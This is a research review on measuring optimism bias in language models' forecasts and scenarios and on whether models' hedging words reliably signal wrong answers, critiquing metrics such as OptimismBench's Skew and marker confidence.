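Studies of models' visions of the future mostly examine content. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) used models instead of a panel of experts to discuss where generative AI is heading, and identified themes such as geopolitical tension and economic inequality. Lantta's master's thesis, *ChatGPT, describe the future in 2050* (2025), examines religious themes.

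The evidence on tone consists mainly of impressions, and they conflict. In How Is AI Changing Science's *Response to the LLM discussion on Investigating Possible Futures*, an anthropologist who studies the future calls a discussion among models "inherently optimistic" because it kept returning to how to solve problems. But the blog post *Claude's Dark Spiritual AI Futurism* describes giving Claude Opus a list of prophecies for the years up to 2022 and asking for more, and the continuation was dark, as the title indicates. Neither source measured tone, but together they suggest that the framing of a request can set it.

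### From stories to forecasts

The fiction results may not apply to forecasts, because a novelist may choose an ending to satisfy readers, whereas a forecaster is supposed to describe what will happen. But the same training shapes a model's stories and its essays, and the positive tone also appears outside fiction. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how models rewrite arguments, cites several papers that found model text more positive than human text, and warns that a shift in tone could turn an argument against something into an argument for it.

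It is unclear whether a change in tone also changes predictions. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models answer as imaginary American voters. Some voters had only basic details based on census data, while others had descriptions that a model wrote with increasing length and freedom. The sentiment tool TextBlob scored the freer descriptions as more positive, and the elections simulated with them were further from the real results. In one simulation of the 2024 election, voters with the freest descriptions gave the Democrats every state. But the descriptions added opinions and occupations as well as a more positive tone, so the experiment cannot show that the tone caused the error. Optimism in the estimates themselves needs a different kind of measurement. Liu and Kirshner (2024) found such optimism in GPT-4 in *The Futures Too Bright*,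 and *OptimismBench* (2026) tests for it with paired questions about success and failure.

The simplest way to check where a hopeful ending comes from is to have people write scenarios from the same brief, without a model. If their endings are just as hopeful, the form explains it, since policy essays often close with something readers can do. Published scenarios are a cheaper but less exact comparison. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, from a policy institute, gives each of its AI scenarios two endings. These would also be useful for testing a scorer, because the story before them is the same. If raters judge one ending to be much more hopeful than the other and the scorer doesn't, the scorer is unsuitable.

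Another control changes the request from "Write a scenario about AI in 2035" to "Write the scenario about AI in 2035 that you consider most probable". If the lift shrinks, the original ending probably followed a storytelling convention. If it stays, the model may consider the good outcome probable, or it may end everything it writes that way. Asking the model for the outcome's probability in a separate conversation can help distinguish these two explanations.

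The last control is to give the model and the human writers the same outcome, for example that an AI accident kills 200 people in 2031 and no new regulation follows. Any remaining difference in tone between their endings must come from the wording or from events they add, such as a memorial or a promise of reform. Raters can list these added events. The researcher must also check that the model followed the brief, because GPT-4 produced the requested arc only 54% of the time.

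Such tests can reuse wording from existing prompts. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses a prompt that asks for scenarios of about 300 words, set in 2029, about harm from generative AI in the news, and forbids solutions, analysis and conclusions. Running the prompt with and without that ban would show how much of the hope comes from advice that the model adds at the end. *Narrative Landscape* (2026) told GPT-5 to write as "a hopeful writer who believes in human resilience" in one condition, and to confront readers with difficult truths in another. Scenarios written under both instructions would show how far a model's tone can move and where its default lies between them. The default also depends on the set-up. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) reports preliminary findings that the same model writes markedly different novels depending on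 the prompt, the workflow and how users access it.

A researcher can test whether an ending affects what readers believe by giving one group the whole sample passage and another the passage without its last sentence. Both groups then estimate the probability of a serious AI accident before 2031. The last sentence contains no information about accidents, so if the first group gives lower estimates, the sentence's hopeful tone has changed what those readers believe.

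## Testing for optimism in the probabilities

A forecast can sound cheerful and still be accurate, so optimism has to be measured from the probabilities. Forecasts are optimistic if their probabilities tend to be too high for welcome outcomes or too low for unwelcome ones. Expected calibration error cannot detect this because it does not record the direction of errors or separate welcome events from unwelcome ones.

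### Optimism bias in people

Psychologists call this tendency to favour welcome outcomes optimism bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes two ways to measure it. In a direct comparison, people say whether their own risk of, for example, a heart attack is above or below average. In an indirect comparison, they estimate their own risk and another person's separately, and the researcher subtracts one from the other. One person's risk may really be below average, but the average risk of a group's members can't be lower than the group's average.

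The same study adapts the indirect comparison to language models by asking each model to estimate how likely a good or bad situation is for an abstract person, and then for itself. This design does not suit most forecasts, because events such as recessions and elections are not specific to one forecaster. A test of such forecasts has to compare the probabilities with each other, with the evidence or with what happened.

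### How OptimismBench works

*OptimismBench*, published in July 2026, compares a model's probabilities with each other. Its 60 short scenarios describe uncertain situations in everyday life, study, work, business, health and public policy. In one, a student has attended most classes before an exam but finds some topics unfamiliar. The model gives the probability that the student passes and, in response to a separate prompt, the probability that the student does not pass. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 100. The people and events are invented, so there are no real outcomes to check the answers against.

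The measure is called Skew:

Skew = success estimate − (100 − failure estimate)

A model that gives 60 to success and 50 to failure scores +10. The researchers average the scores over all scenarios and interpret a positive average as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. They leave out answers of exactly 50, which they treat as refusals, but including them changes no model's average by more than 1.3 points.

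Fifteen control items state the odds, such as one about an investor who funds 10% of applicants. Every model repeated the stated figure, so Skew on these items was zero. On the 60 scenarios without stated odds, average Skew differed significantly from zero for all 16 models.

| Provider | Average Skew |
|---|---|
| Zhipu | GLM-4.7-flash +16.6, GLM-4.5-Air +5.0 |
| Meta | Llama 3.3-70B +13.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4-mini +13.1, GPT-5.4 +10.0, GPT-OSS-120B +6.3 |
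| Mistral | Mistral Large +12.2, Mistral Small +9.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B +11.2, Qwen3-Next-80B +9.6 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 +10.3 |
| Google | Gemini Flash 3 +5.1, Gemini Pro 3.1 +4.2 |
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5 +6.1, Opus 4.6 −5.1, Sonnet 4.6 −7.7 |

The researchers also compared eleven base models, trained only to predict text, with the chat versions developers made from them. The direction of the change depended on the model family.

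| Family | Pairs | Change in Skew from base to chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5 | −5.6 to −16.2 |
| Llama | 4 | +15.2 to +40.9 |
| Gemma | 1 | +53.5 |
| Mistral | 1 | −2.8, with only 11% of the base model's answers usable |

The sign of Skew was stable in the robustness tests, which each covered only a few models. It stayed the same with shorter and longer instructions, and raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the score by less than one point. Rewriting the scenarios to be about "you" or a friend changed the score by less than two points, which the researchers take as evidence that the models were not trying to please the user. In a larger comparison of 17 models in six languages, scores varied much more between models than between languages.

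In the last robustness test, the researchers warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be optimistic and told it to correct for this. Its mean estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0. An optimistic model that corrected itself would lower its estimates of success and raise its estimates of failure, which could leave the mean unchanged. The lower mean may show only that the model gave smaller numbers. The paper doesn't report the estimates of success and failure separately for this test.

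### What Skew measures

Removing the brackets from the formula gives

Skew = success estimate + failure estimate − 100

Swapping the two estimates doesn't change this sum. A model that gives success 70% and failure 40% scores +10, and so does a model that gives success 40% and failure 70%. The second model counts as optimistic even though it rates failure as more likely. In the paper's opening example, a model rates a start-up's success at 70% and its failure at 15%. The model's Skew of −15 counts as pessimism, even though it rates success as far more likely than failure.

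A little algebra shows why. Let t be the probability of success that the evidence supports. Suppose the model adds a points to any event it is asked about, and that optimism adds w points to welcome events and takes w points from unwelcome ones. Then

success estimate = t + a + w

failure estimate = 100 − t + a − w

Skew = 2a

The optimism w cancels out, leaving only the tendency to overrate whatever the question mentions. Optimism that affected only welcome events would raise Skew, while optimism that affected only unwelcome events would lower it, so a model that underestimated risks would count as pessimistic.

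*OptimismBench* partly recognises this. It splits Skew into two parts, the distances of the average success estimate and the average failure estimate from 50. It defines classical optimism as a success estimate above 50 and a failure estimate below 50. But for a classical optimist the two parts have opposite signs and can cancel out, so a model that averaged 60 for success and 40 for failure would have a Skew of zero.

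The paper gives both parts for six models, from a pilot with five runs per question. Each average below is one part plus 50, and the last column is the difference between the two averages.

| Model | Success | Failure | Skew | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
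| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

None of the six fits the paper's definition of classical optimism. Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 fit its definition of pessimism, because their estimates are below 50 for success and above 50 for failure. But both have a positive Skew, so they are counted among the 14 optimistic models. The paper attributes GPT-5.4-mini's score to "joint inflation" of both estimates rather than directional optimism, but still counts the model as optimistic.

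All six models received the same scenarios, so the last column indicates which leaned more towards success. Sonnet 4.6, the most pessimistic model by Skew, leaned slightly less towards failure here than Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1, but the gaps are too small to rank the three with confidence. The column doesn't show whether any model was optimistic in absolute terms, because nobody knows how often people in these invented situations would succeed. The paper calls Sonnet's failure estimates "near-accurate" because they are close to 50, but it has no basis for this without knowing the true rates.

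Gemma's chat version had a Skew of +36, so its estimates for success and failure added up to 136 on average. Chat training clearly caused large changes in how these models assign probabilities, but the totals alone don't show that it made them more optimistic.

A smaller pilot applied the formula to advice. Seven models rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend an action, and then the alternative. Six had negative scores, which the paper describes as caution. But a cautious adviser who rated acting at 10 and waiting at 90 would score zero. Llama 3.3-70B's score of −69.6 means its two ratings added up to about 30, so it recommended neither option strongly.

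### Pairs with nothing to hope for

The control items can't separate optimism from a general tendency to overrate probabilities, because a model can copy the stated odds without judging anything. A better control would use uncertain events that nobody has reason to welcome, with no odds given. Li, He and Li (2026) come close to this in *Beyond Calibration*. They asked Qwen3.8-27B 480 pairs of questions about whether a label did or did not apply to a text, such as whether one sentence followed from another. When the model wrote out its probabilities, each pair added up to 105.4% on average, a Skew of +5.4. When they instead used the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" as its first word, the pairs added up to 73.6%, a Skew of −26.4.

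A Skew as large as those of several models in *OptimismBench* can therefore arise even when there is nothing to be optimistic about. The sign of the Skew can also depend on how the researcher extracts the probability.

Survey researchers call a similar problem acquiescence bias, which *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as a tendency to endorse an assertion whatever its content. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". Agreeing with a statement is a different task from estimating a probability, but a lean that differs between models could produce the mixture of positive and negative scores in *OptimismBench*.

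The study has no human comparison group, which the paper lists as a limitation. Earlier research suggests that people's average Skew on pairs of complementary events would be about zero, even though people are the standard example of optimism bias. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) reports that people's estimates for two such events add up to 1 on average.

A model can also reach zero by keeping its answers consistent. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared people's and GPT-5's estimates of Donald Trump's and Joe Biden's chances of winning particular states in 2020. The sum of people's two estimates for a state differed from 100% by an average of 24.8 points, in either direction. GPT-5's sums differed by almost nothing, but it could see its seven most recent answers. Anyone testing the sum should therefore ask the two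 questions in separate conversations, as *OptimismBench* does.

Consistency is also a poor test for optimism. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) points out that a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. That forecaster gives a probability of 100% to the rise happening and 0% to it not happening, so Skew is zero.

The sum of the two answers is still worth checking as a sign of forecast quality. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used such pairs for one of ten consistency tests, but did not interpret the result as optimism. Forecasters that were more consistent overall tended to have better Brier scores.

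### Changing who benefits

For questions without a known outcome, a cleaner test keeps the event and the evidence the same and changes only whether the event is welcome. Suppose a council will vote on a new road and its members are evenly divided. In one version, Ana's shop will gain customers if the road goes ahead. In the other, Ana will lose her garden. Both versions ask for the probability that the council approves the road:

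effect of welcomeness = estimate when approval helps Ana − estimate when it harms her

The evidence and any general lean towards high numbers affect both estimates equally, so the difference between the estimates reflects optimism on Ana's behalf. The sentence about Ana must not contain evidence about the vote, because one sentence can change an estimate a lot. In *OptimismBench*, adding a favourable detail to a scenario, such as the student having answered practice questions correctly, raised estimates by 13 to 15 points. A sensible forecaster would also raise the estimate after reading such a detail.

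The wording needs balancing too. In *OptimismBench*, the unwelcome outcome often contains "not", as in "does not pass the exam", so an effect of negation could look like an effect of whether the outcome is welcome. Huang (2026) deals with a similar problem in moral dilemmas by reversing every logically irrelevant feature in balanced pairs (*The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*). In the road example, half the questions could ask whether the council approves the road and half whether the council rejects it, with each wording used equally often for good and bad news.

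### Signed errors on resolved questions

Once outcomes are known, a researcher can measure optimism directly. The signed error of a forecast is p − o, the difference that the Brier score squares, with "yes" counting as 1. A positive average means that the forecaster overestimated "yes". The researcher calculates this average separately for questions where "yes" is welcome and questions where it is unwelcome:

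optimism score = mean (p − o) where "yes" is welcome − mean (p − o) where "yes" is unwelcome

| Forecaster | Error, "yes" welcome | Error, "yes" unwelcome | Optimism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | +0.10 | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Pessimist | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| Overrates every "yes" | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Optimist who also overrates every "yes" | +0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |

Unlike Skew, this score separates optimism from a general bias towards "yes". The two errors should appear next to the score, because the first and last forecasters score the same but need different corrections.

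Forecasts that stay too close to 50% can produce a misleading optimism score if welcome events are rarer than unwelcome ones. Suppose 30% of the welcome events and 70% of the unwelcome ones happen, and a forecaster gives 50% to everything. The errors are +0.20 for welcome events and −0.20 for unwelcome ones, and the difference between them gives a score of 0.40. The forecasts are too optimistic, even though the forecaster ignored which events were welcome. Choosing two groups of questions with similar frequencies of "yes" reduces this problem. Another option is to compare the model with human forecasters on the same questions.

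Skew does not have this weakness. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) applies a theory of human judgement in which people mix their evidence with a prior belief centred on 50%. This might turn 80% and 20% into 65% and 35%, which still add up to 100%.

### Who decides what is welcome

The optimism score depends on labels that people disagree about. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) compared polls from the 2024 US presidential election with models' estimates of the candidates' popularity. Many models estimated that 60% to 80% or more of voters viewed Kamala Harris favourably, when the polls were almost evenly split. Their estimates for Trump were closer to the polls, too high compared with some and too low compared with others. *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I* (2024) also found that models' direct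 predictions generally favoured Democrats in swing states.

If a model overestimates the probability of Democratic victories by 0.10 and underestimates that of Republican victories by 0.10, its optimism score would be +0.20 with a panel of Democrats judging which outcomes are good and −0.20 with a panel of Republicans. It is clearer to describe these errors as a partisan lean.

Raters with different politics and interests should therefore label each event as welcome, unwelcome, neutral or disputed. The main score can use only the events on which nearly all raters agree. In the sample passage about AI in 2030, they would probably agree that a serious accident is unwelcome. They might disagree about the automation of software engineering, which could save employers money and put programmers out of work. Disputed events can be scored separately for each group of raters, and neutral events can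 be used to estimate the general bias towards "yes".

The label records whether a "yes" answer would be welcome, whatever the question's topic. For example, "Will a malaria vaccine fail its trial?" is about medical progress, but a "yes" would be unwelcome.

### Applying the test to model forecasts

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) uses labels of this kind for models' predictions of their own behaviour. It subtracts the actual rate of a behaviour from the predicted rate and records whether an overestimate or an underestimate would flatter the model. Models' predictions about themselves were 0.19 too low on average, but this figure alone does not show whether they flattered themselves, because underestimating how often one causes harm is flattering while underestimating one's accuracy is modest. To separate self-flattery from a general error, the study also has models answer the same question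 about "capable AI agents in general" and takes the difference.

Studies of financial forecasts often report optimism based only on forecasts where a higher number is better news. Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) found in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* that a model's forecasts of stock returns were higher than the returns that followed, which is optimistic from a shareholder's point of view. But the forecasts also relied too heavily on recent performance, which could push them up after a good period and down after a bad one. Forecasts of unwelcome events for the same companies, such as bankruptcies or dividend cuts, would help show whether a preference for good news played any part.

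*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) offers a way to look for the cause of optimism. A model reads news about a company and predicts a positive or negative return. The researchers then adjust an internal feature of the model associated with positive sentiment, and compare the effect with telling the model to be "less optimistic". If the feature drives optimism, turning it down should lower the probabilities of welcome events and raise those of unwelcome ones. If all the probabilities fall, the feature affects something more general than optimism.

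Forecasts on public platforms cover a wider range of events. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their mean signed errors were +0.118, +0.071 and +0.140, so all three overestimated how often the answer would be "yes". This alone is not evidence of optimism, because "yes" could mean a peace agreement or a war.

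Spiro splits the errors on a smaller set of 259 questions by topic. The models' average error was +0.249 for technology and +0.074 for geopolitics. That pattern would fit optimism if "yes" usually meant progress in technology and conflict in geopolitics, but a technology question may also be about a cyberattack. Only 24 questions were about technology, and human forecasters had an almost identical error of +0.250 on the 16 resolved before ChatGPT's release. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training, which would make their errors smaller.

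Labelling the answers in such a dataset as welcome or unwelcome would allow a proper test, if it contains enough questions of both kinds. GPT-4o's Brier score of 0.183 and mean error of +0.118 imply that its errors had a standard deviation of about 0.41. With 200 independent questions in each group, the standard error of the optimism score would be 0.41 × √(1/200 + 1/200), or about 0.04. A true score of 0.20 would then be easy to distinguish from chance, but reliably detecting one of 0.05 would take more than 1,000 questions in each group.

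## Whether hedges mark wrong answers

Most of the evidence on hedging comes from factual and reasoning questions. These already have answers, so a researcher can check immediately whether a model hedges more when it is wrong. With forecasts, the researcher has to wait for the outcomes. The existing evidence may not apply to forecasts, because a model that gets a capital city wrong lacks knowledge that somebody has, whereas a model can misjudge an election even after using all the available evidence.

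### Two values for one phrase

The plainest test of a hedge is how often the model is right when it uses it. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, call this the marker confidence of a phrase:

marker confidence = correct answers that contain the phrase ÷ all answers that contain it

If a model writes "fairly certain" in 50 answers and 40 of them are right, the marker confidence of that phrase is 0.80. The value applies only to that model and that set of questions, and it doesn't depend on what people take the phrase to mean. If a model used "perhaps" only in the answers it was most likely to get right, the word would have a high marker confidence, and a reader who knew this could rely on the word as a sign of accuracy.

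*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) studies conflicts between a model's own knowledge and the documents it is given. It reports measured values for two models, with answers grouped by the wording of the part that states the model's own knowledge.

| Wording | Qwen: answers | Qwen: right | Llama: answers | Llama: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
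| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
| None of these | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

Accuracy falls as the wording weakens, so the markers help predict whether an answer is right. But Qwen used none in about two thirds of its answers. Both models' unmarked answers were right about as often as their average answer (62% for Qwen and 60% for Llama), so readers could infer almost nothing about accuracy from a missing marker.

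Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, replace correctness with the model's internal confidence. The marker internal confidence of a phrase is the model's average internal confidence in the sentences that contain it. If a model writes "I think" in four sentences, and its internal confidence in them is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the marker internal confidence is 0.75. If only two of the four sentences are true, the marker confidence is 0.50. The gap of 0.25 means that the model's internal confidence is too high when it writes "I think", and choosing a phrase that reflects that confidence more faithfully would not fix this.

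### Estimating internal confidence from samples

To estimate internal confidence, Liu and Cohan ask the model the same question 20 more times. A model judge then compares each new answer with the original sentence and decides whether it agrees, contradicts it or leaves the matter open:

internal confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers + 0.5 × open answers) ÷ 20

If four answers contradict the sentence and four leave it open, internal confidence is 1 − 6/20, or 0.70. The judge matched human labels 98% of the time on 300 examples. The formula always gives 0.5 to a side remark that no other sample mentions, however sure the model would be of it if asked.

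Resampling measures whether a model gives the same answer repeatedly, and that answer can be wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a mistake self-consistent if the model's default answer is wrong and every further sample means the same thing. Such a mistake gets an internal confidence of 1.0.

Models often repeat the same mistake when resampled. According to *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), over 68% of the confident errors of chat-tuned models persisted across ten new samples. Among answers to which the models gave a probability of at least 95%, agreement between samples distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen-8B. The spread of the token probabilities in the models' last layer did better, at 0.69 and 0.73, so the models contained some information about these errors that resampling did not reveal. Larger models have this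 problem too. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites an experiment on graduate-level science questions in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time when more than 80% of its samples agreed.

Token probabilities have faults too, and *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) treats both kinds of estimate as proxies for a model's uncertainty. A hedge that disagrees with one of these estimates may be unfaithful, or the estimate may be wrong.

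A plain average of faithfulness, which Yona and colleagues define as the match between wording and internal confidence, can also make models that never hedge look better than they are. Suppose a model states 100 answers flatly, with a decisiveness of 1.0, and its internal confidence is 1.0 in 90 of them and 0.2 in the other ten. Its average faithfulness is 0.92, because its wording matches its confidence in most of the answers. Giving equal weight to the two levels of confidence lowers the score to 0.60. On this equally weighted version, *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) reports 0.76 to 0.80 after fine-tuning for faithful hedging, above the 0.5 to 0.7 typical of leading models, so training can improve the match. But even a perfectly faithful model would state a wrong answer without a hedge if it gave that answer consistently.

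### Whether a phrase keeps its value

A phrase's past record is useful only if it holds for new questions. Liu and colleagues calculated marker confidence for seven models on training questions from seven sets, on subjects including law, medicine, mathematics and everyday reasoning. They then used each phrase's value as the model's confidence when the phrase appeared in answers to other questions. The expected calibration error averaged 0.08 when the new questions came from the same set and 0.18 when they came from a different one. Asking the models for a percentage instead gave an error of 0.17.

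The low calibration error within a set is weak evidence that the phrases separate right answers from wrong ones, because giving every phrase the model's average accuracy on that set would also produce a low error. The phrases' values largely followed the difficulty of the questions, with an average correlation of 0.76 between a phrase's value and the model's accuracy on a set. The order of the phrases was unstable, with an average rank correlation between sets of 0.21, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Values for rare phrases are noisy, since a phrase with seven right answers out of ten has a standard error of 0.14. This doesn't seem to explain the instability, because the correlation was still 0.21 when Liu and colleagues kept only phrases with at least 100 uses.

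A model's accuracy can change between subjects while its wording still matches its own confidence. Liu and Cohan tested this possibility with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They used each phrase's marker internal confidence to predict the model's internal confidence in new sentences. Every model's average error was higher across tasks than within a task, with models ranging from 0.08 to 0.16 within a task and from 0.12 to 0.29 across tasks. The values below are for one of the models, Qwen3-32B.

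| Phrase | Obscure facts | Spotting false statements by a model | Common misconceptions | Science exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| "likely" | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| "might" | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| "possibly" | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

This model is more confident when it writes "possibly" in a science exam than when it writes "probably" about an obscure fact. The confidence values for different phrases are also close together. On common misconceptions, all four are within 0.04 of each other, although most people would put "probably" far above "possibly".

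Liu and Cohan measure the bunching with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the phrases' values divided by their mean. The coefficient averaged between 0.08 and 0.29, depending on the model. At a mean of 0.8, this corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.23. A model that picked its hedges at random would have a coefficient near zero, because every phrase would have the same average confidence behind it. The models' internal confidence generally ran from 0 to 1 within a task, so they had differences to express. When Liu and Cohan told four of the models that they had excellent awareness of their own uncertainty, the values bunched together even more.

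Liu and Cohan included sentences without any hedge as a separate category when they ranked phrases, and the median model had a rank correlation of 0.77 between tasks. Without that category, the median fell to 0.39. The correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models, and for Qwen3-32B it went from 0.88 to 0.27.

One category can raise the rank correlation by itself. If there are six categories, and unhedged sentences always rank first while the other five fall in random order in each task, the expected rank correlation is 0.43, even though the hedges have no consistent order. With only three categories, it would be 0.75. Most of the models therefore distinguish fairly reliably between hedging and not hedging, but much less reliably between one hedge and another.

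A model's internal confidence in a single answer can be far from its average for the phrase used. GPT-5's internal confidence behind "not completely sure" averaged 0.26 on questions about obscure facts, but it was 0.80 when the model used the phrase in naming the writers of the first episode of *Lost*. Its confidence behind "often" averaged 0.89 on science questions but was 0.25 for a sentence about cold oceans and algae. "Often" doesn't always express doubt, so its variation is unsurprising.

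### Hedges that nobody requested

Liu and Cohan's prompt told the models to hedge, but Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, studied the hedges that models add unprompted. Before scoring any answers, they registered the prediction that wrong answers would still sound confident. They asked five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions with the instruction to answer "accurately and concisely". They asked each question both in full and with its main subject removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became one about the tribe of "this chief".

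Raters put the wording of each answer into one of three classes.

| Class | Wording |
|---|---|
| Hedged | "I think", "might" |
| Qualified | "likely", "generally", and any plain statement |
| Assertive | "definitely" |

"Likely" does not count as a hedge under these rules, although most of the word lists researchers use include it. The study therefore finds a higher share of unhedged answers than an ordinary hedge count would.

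Two authors each scored about half of the answers, and both scored a common sample. Their kappa for the wording was at first only 0.498. They reread the registered definitions and scored the wording again, as the registered protocol allowed, and then agreed on all 359 answers. The authors kept no record of how they resolved disagreements, and used one rater's labels for the common sample.

The two raters agreed well from the start on whether answers were correct, with a kappa of 0.853, but both had marked many replies that only asked for the missing information as wrong answers. The rules said to count these as abstentions. Both raters labelled all 19 such replies in the common sample "incorrect". Sadi and colleagues then used an AI assistant to help review 468 replies that contained a refusal or a request for clarification, and relabelled 247 of them as abstentions.

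Before this audit, replies such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" counted as wrong answers. Because these replies contain hedges, counting them as wrong made hedging look like a better sign of error than it was. An earlier preprint contains the uncorrected figures.

After the audit, 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. That share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Hedges were still more common in wrong answers (24.7%) than in right ones (11.1%), and the wording separated the two with an AUROC of 0.56.

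The models hardly hedged more when a question was missing its main subject. They asked for clarification or declined to answer in 33.7% of these cases and guessed in the rest. The guesses were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for answers to complete questions. Of the wrong guesses, 27.3% contained a hedge, compared with 22.3% of the wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that chance could explain. Only 27 of the 471 guesses mentioned the missing information or the assumption behind the answer.

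The instruction to be concise may have discouraged hedging, and the models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Fourteen of the questions referred to answer options that the models weren't given. The result describes short answers from open models under those conditions.

### Tentative words in explanations and reasoning

Hedges look more informative in text that explains an answer. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, label what teachers said in mathematics lessons, for example as repeating a pupil's words or asking a pupil to justify an answer. The models gave a short reason for each label, and the researchers compared the labels with those of trained educators. Across 30,300 labels, the reasons given for wrong labels contained more tentative words such as "might" and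 "could". Ahtisham and colleagues report that faulty reasons were five times more likely to rely on hedging.

They also trained a classifier to predict whether a label was right from the model's reason for it. It succeeded 81% of the time on labels held back from training, with an F1 score of 0.83. Always guessing the more common outcome would have succeeded about 54% of the time, judging by the published scores. But the classifier's success doesn't measure hedging, because it used thousands of different words. The word "verbatim", for instance, was a sign that a label for repeating a pupil's words was correct. The researchers removed common English words before training, which may have taken out "might" and "could". They also split the data at random, so the training and test data may have included different models' reasons for labelling the same remark.

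Some of the tentative words may not express the model's doubt. The paper's example of leaked uncertainty comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanation for a wrong label. The explanation describes a teacher rephrasing a pupil's point that "the measurement might not be the whole volume". The "might" is part of the discussion of a floating object, and the model does not hedge its label.

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and this text offers a larger supply of hedges. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, collected it from seven models on three sets of multiple-choice questions, 5,455 cases in all. Three of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed only a summary of their reasoning. For each model, the researchers built one list of hedges and another of phrases that announce a check, such as "let me verify". They combined the counts in a ratio:

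hedge-to-verify ratio = hedges ÷ (checks + 1)

A text with six hedges scores 2.0 if it has two checks and 1.0 if it has five. The idea is that a doubt matters less if the model then checked it.

Answers whose reasoning contained no hedges were right 96.1% of the time. They made up a quarter of all answers, but the share varied from 0.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 53.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only four of Gemini's seven unhedged answers were right. Pandey and colleagues re-examined all 54 apparent errors among the unhedged answers and concluded that only eight were real, with the rest due to faulty answer keys, grading problems or ambiguous questions. That would raise the accuracy to 99.4%. They did not re-examine the errors among the hedged answers, many of which may have had the same causes, so there is no corrected figure for hedged answers to compare with it.

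Although a lack of hedges in the reasoning was good evidence that an answer was right, a hedge was poor evidence that it was wrong. Overall accuracy was about 80%, which implies that answers with hedged reasoning were still right about three quarters of the time.

Over the full range of the ratio, the average AUROC was 0.75, about the same as for the models' own stated percentages (0.75) and a measure based on ten samples (0.74). Combining the ratio with the percentages gave 0.79. Part of the signal probably comes from text length, because the ratio is not adjusted for it and a longer text has more room for hedges. Length alone reached an AUROC of 0.70, which is consistent with models writing more about harder questions. The markers also depend on style, and Pandey and colleagues warn that a prompt that suppresses hedging could disrupt the method.

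*Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, an earlier study by Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025), had a similar result. According to Pandey and colleagues' summary, accuracy was up to 40% lower in relative terms (for example, 30% instead of 50%) when the reasoning contained certain hedging words.

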